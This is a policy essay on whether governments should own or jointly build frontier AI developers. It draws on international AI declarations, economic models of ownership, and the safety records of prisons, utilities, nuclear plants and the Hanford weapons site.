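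In November, France, Canada and others signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe. The signatories promised outside testing and shared warnings about incidents, but did not promise a joint laboratory. Later that month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

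Joint development has mostly been a European goal, and its purpose is independence. In a June motion, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, two Dutch members of parliament, Klos and Dassen (2026), asked their government to work with European partners on the compute, research and talent needed for frontier models, so that access would not depend on other countries' decisions. In December, the French presidency announced the European Future AI Initiative, which is to create the new European laboratory. The announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), lists the initiators as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission. The leaders of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission had also signed the September call, so they want both international limits on frontier AI and a developer of their own.

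No major government appears to have proposed merging its frontier work with that of the American companies. Forethought expects a joint project to begin with a coalition of other democracies, which would then bargain with Washington. Such a coalition has some support. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some choice over their technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help organise them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

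## What ownership did to safety in older industries

No government has owned a frontier AI developer, so evidence on whether public ownership makes dangerous work safer has to come from other industries. Prisons, power stations and waterworks have had both public and private owners, and governments have run weapons plants for decades. None of these is much like an AI company, so the reasons for each result matter at least as much as the result itself.

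### Safety that a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. If a contract could specify everything, the choice wouldn't matter. Real contracts can't, and whoever owns the facility decides what the contract leaves open. The same reasoning applies to regulation, because rules can't cover every situation either.

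In their model, a manager can work on ideas that cut costs but lower quality and on ideas that raise quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone but has to negotiate with the government to be paid for better quality, and the two sides split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of idea. The government can use part of an idea without the employee who had it. The share it can't use without that employee is λ, which runs from 0 for someone easily replaced to 1 for someone irreplaceable.

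The table shows how much of each effect the manager takes into account.

| | Savings | Damage to quality | Improvements in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | All | All | All |
| Private owner | All | None | Half |
| Public employee | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

Suppose the manager of an AI laboratory has two ideas that the contract doesn't cover. The first, a cheaper way to test, would take $2 million of effort to develop, save $10 million and do $9 million of damage to safety, a net loss to society of $1 million. The second, a better safeguard, would take $3 million of effort and be worth $10 million, a net gain of $7 million.

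A private owner develops both. The cheaper testing earns the owner $8 million after the cost of the effort, and the owner's half of the safeguard's value, $5 million, exceeds the $3 million it takes to develop. Society gains $6 million overall. A public employee with a λ of 0.5 gets a quarter of any net benefit, which is $2.5 million for the safeguard and $250,000 for the cheaper testing. Neither amount covers the effort, so the employee develops neither and society gains nothing. Private ownership is better for society here, even though it makes testing worse.

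Public ownership does better than private ownership if the public employee is irreplaceable (a λ of 1). The employee then gets $5 million for the safeguard and develops it, but still has no reason to cheapen the testing, so society gains $7 million. Public ownership also does better if the safeguard is worth only $5 million, because a private owner would then drop it and keep the cheaper testing.

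Frontier AI has features of both cases. Skimping on tests could do enormous damage, and nobody can yet write a rule that fully defines a safe system, which favours public ownership. But safety methods still need a lot of invention, which favours private ownership. The few people who can run the largest training jobs are hard to replace, so the government might have to reward their ideas well, unless civil-service pay rules stopped it. The model therefore does not clearly favour either form of ownership for AI, but it suggests that the case for public ownership will weaken if researchers learn to write better safety standards.

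Hart and colleagues would leave weapons design to companies, because an army can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a lot. They would keep nuclear stockpiles public, because a private owner could withhold the weapons in an emergency and demand money. A government can dismiss a general it distrusts, but it can't remove a company until the company breaks its contract. The Pentagon made a similar argument about Anthropic.

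Their evidence is limited and comes mostly from prisons. Private prisons cost perhaps 10 percent less per prisoner. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state played this down because the prisons may have counted injuries differently. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won a contract to hold immigrants partly by planning to pay low wages, and it hired former warehouse guards. During a riot in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Federal officials worked on the site but had failed to enforce the contract.

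In the basic model, the government wants what is best for the public, but Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who don't. Politicians who take bribes privatise too much, because a company will pay more for a contract than an employee will for a job, while those who reward supporters with jobs keep too much in public hands.

### Whether public plants obey the rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public agencies with private firms under two American environmental laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and almost all the utilities. The regressions adjusted for size, earlier violations, local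 incomes and differences between states and years, among other things.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any violation during the year | 1 percentage point more likely, about 9 percent above average | Yes |
| Air: high-priority violation | 1 percentage point more likely, about 20 percent above average | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 0.02 more a year, 14 percent above average | Yes |
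| Water: monitoring and reporting violations | 0.18 more a year, 29 percent above average | Yes |
| Air: fine after a violation | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Air: any punitive measure after a violation | About 1 percent less likely | No |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | About 3 percent less likely | No |

The gaps are modest. The figure for health violations amounts to one extra violation a year for every 50 public utilities.

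Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gaps to the different pressures on managers and regulators. A private water company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise the money. A regulator who fines the city takes money from the people the law protects, and can't realistically threaten to close their only waterworks. Public agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and then got Congress to exempt the dam.

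These results don't prove that ownership causes violations. Public hospitals and utilities may work in harder conditions because they often have to serve people private providers avoid. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, the gap in compliance was no longer significant. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

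The study covers air and water laws, which spell out what a facility must do. Hart and colleagues expect private owners to cut corners on what a rule can't spell out, so the two don't conflict. Together, they suggest that private companies may do better where safety consists of meeting a written standard, and public ones where it depends on judgement that no inspector can check. AI safety currently depends far more on judgement than on written standards.

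### Nuclear plants with more to lose from a shutdown

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Most of the sellers were already private companies, although Americans call them "public utilities", so this was not privatisation. But the sales changed the owners' incentives, because state regulators had let the utilities charge prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stood idle.

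Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that weren't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends. She found fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, and less radiation exposure among workers. These reactors also generated considerably more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

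Unsafe events are rare at nuclear plants, so the estimates are imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods behind such estimates and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. The effects were not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019), but the improvement in safety looks doubtful. Even so, there is no sign that a stronger profit motive made the plants more dangerous.

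Hausman's explanation is that safety was profitable, because a running reactor earns a lot from cheap fuel and an accident can close it for months. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) stressed that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to shut unsafe plants. The owners have limited liability for a catastrophe, so profit alone wouldn't make them careful enough. The data also can't show directly whether a catastrophe became less likely.

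An earlier study for the nuclear regulator reviewed more than 250 documents on American airlines and railways and British nuclear power. *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001) reports that the researchers, led by Vicki Bier, found no widespread lapses after deregulation, and that air and rail safety improved in the long run. But they found that rapid change could be dangerous, especially when mergers or staff cuts left people with unfamiliar jobs. The same could happen if a government took over an AI company, since staff might leave and teams might merge within weeks.

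### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a near-monopoly on American nuclear technology in 1946. In 1954 it opened the field to companies and gave the commission the jobs of making nuclear weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping that power safe. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The government was in a hurry because it feared that the Soviet Union would build useful reactors first, and one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race".

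In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commission refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor, and would let its congressional oversight committee see it only in confidence. It then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. In 1966, while the reactor was running, a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody, but it doesn't suggest that the advisers had been too cautious.

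The threat of public ownership gave the commission another reason to keep its rules light. Also in 1956, two Democrats proposed that it build six reactors of its own. The bill narrowly failed, but the commission knew that Congress might try again if private companies moved too slowly. The prospect of state competition thus seems to have weakened the companies' regulator, whereas supporters of a public option for AI hope that such competition will improve companies' behaviour.

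By the late 1960s companies were building much larger reactors, and the commission's own advisers worried that a melting core could break through the containment building. The main protection was an emergency system that would flood the core with water. The commission diverted money from research on such accidents to its favourite project, a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. In small-scale tests of the emergency system in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the water escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The test equipment differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the tests didn't prove that the system would fail. The commission nevertheless tried to keep the results from the public and even from Congress while it drafted new rules.

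Walker, who was the official historian of the agency that took over nuclear regulation, also credits the commission's staff with high standards and cautious assumptions. They were also overworked. Between 1965 and 1970, their caseload grew by about 600 percent, while the staff grew by only about 50 percent.

In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the Atomic Energy Commission in two (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and weapons. Supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the two jobs separated, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Richard Nixon had asked for a split partly to speed up licensing.

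Private companies owned the reactors in these disputes, so the history is mainly a warning about agencies that promote the industry they regulate. An agency that owned AI companies or held shares in them would have a similar conflict of interest, and would also have its own money at stake.

### Hanford and the weapons plants

The commission did own the plants that made nuclear weapons. Hanford, a Manhattan Project site in Washington State, made most of the plutonium for American warheads for more than four decades. Contractors ran the site, with General Electric replacing DuPont in 1946. The operators poured contaminated liquid into the ground and stored the most radioactive waste in underground tanks. The 177 tanks hold about 56 million gallons, and more than 60 of them are thought to have leaked. The government expects the rest of the clean-up to cost more than $300 billion and take decades.

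Some of the contamination was deliberate. In December 1949 Hanford released radioactive iodine to help the air force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. The amount was hundreds of times what escaped in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. People who lived downwind found out in 1986, when the government released old documents.

Hanford shows that removing the profit motive isn't enough to make an industry safe. It doesn't show that private owners would have been cleaner, since private companies also dumped toxic waste in those years. The government wanted plutonium quickly, secrecy kept neighbours from complaining, and the agency that set production targets also judged whether the plants were safe. In Hart and colleagues' model, a public manager protects quality because the government has to approve each cost cut, but at Hanford the government itself was willing to sacrifice safety.

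The 1974 split didn't change this, because the new regulator got no authority over most weapons plants. The Department of Energy, which took them over in 1977, argued that hazardous-waste law didn't cover its nuclear weapons work until a federal court ruled against it in 1984. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states couldn't fine federal plants for past violations of that law, and Congress had to change the law. Konisky and Teodoro describe the same problem on a much smaller scale.

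In 1988, Congress created an outside watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It can inspect weapons plants and make recommendations, but it can't fine anyone, and the energy secretary may reject its advice. The board has also had to defend its remit. In the legal opinion *Oversight of Worker Safety by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, its acting general counsel argued that the board's duties have always included the safety of workers as well as the public (Blaine, 2019).

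### Politicians as owners

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, warns of two opposite problems in its guidelines on state-owned companies. Politicians may interfere in a company's daily business for their own ends, or the state may be such a distant owner that nobody holds the managers to account. The OECD advises governments to set broad goals, publish them, appoint a qualified board and then let the managers run the company. It also recommends separating the officials who act as owners from those who regulate the industry.

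In an OECD survey published in 2018, 42 percent of the 347 executives and board members who answered said corrupt or other irregular practices had occurred in their state-owned company in the previous three years. This shows the problem is common, but without a matching figure for private companies, it doesn't show that state ownership causes it.

The advice to leave managers alone conflicts with one reason people want public ownership of AI, which is to let elected leaders stop a dangerous release. Ministers who can stop a release for safety can also rush one out before an election. A government could limit this risk by letting ministers delay a model but not overrule a failed safety test. Ministers should put any such order in writing and send it to the legislature.

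### Applying the lessons to AI

The most directly applicable lesson is that a public AI developer would need an outside regulator at least as much as a private one does. The regulator should not report to whoever runs the project, and it should be able to stop a training run, because a fine would only move public money around. After the dispute over the reactor near Detroit, Congress made one useful reform by requiring the safety advisers' reports on licence applications to be public. Officials could still overrule the advisers, but they could no longer hide that they had done so. An AI programme would have to keep some test results secret, but it could still publish whether its advisers had objected.

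Hausman's result is harder to apply to AI. An accident stops a reactor from earning money, but an AI company can usually keep selling a model after an incident. A reactor that opens three months late loses three months of sales, whereas a late AI model may lose its customers to a rival. A regulator could recreate some of the reactor owners' incentive by suspending models after serious incidents. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, a week without revenue could leave the company with up to $1.3 billion in uncovered costs. Suspensions would work for private companies without any change of ownership. They would be a weaker incentive for a public developer, because the treasury could cover the loss.

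Nuclear regulators can count emergency shutdowns and fires, and water inspectors can measure contaminants. AI has no comparable record, partly because companies define and report incidents differently. Even a good record might be a poor guide to the worst risks, since a new model can have abilities that earlier ones lacked. It would therefore be hard for a state that took over an AI company to show that safety had improved, or for voters to tell if it had got worse.
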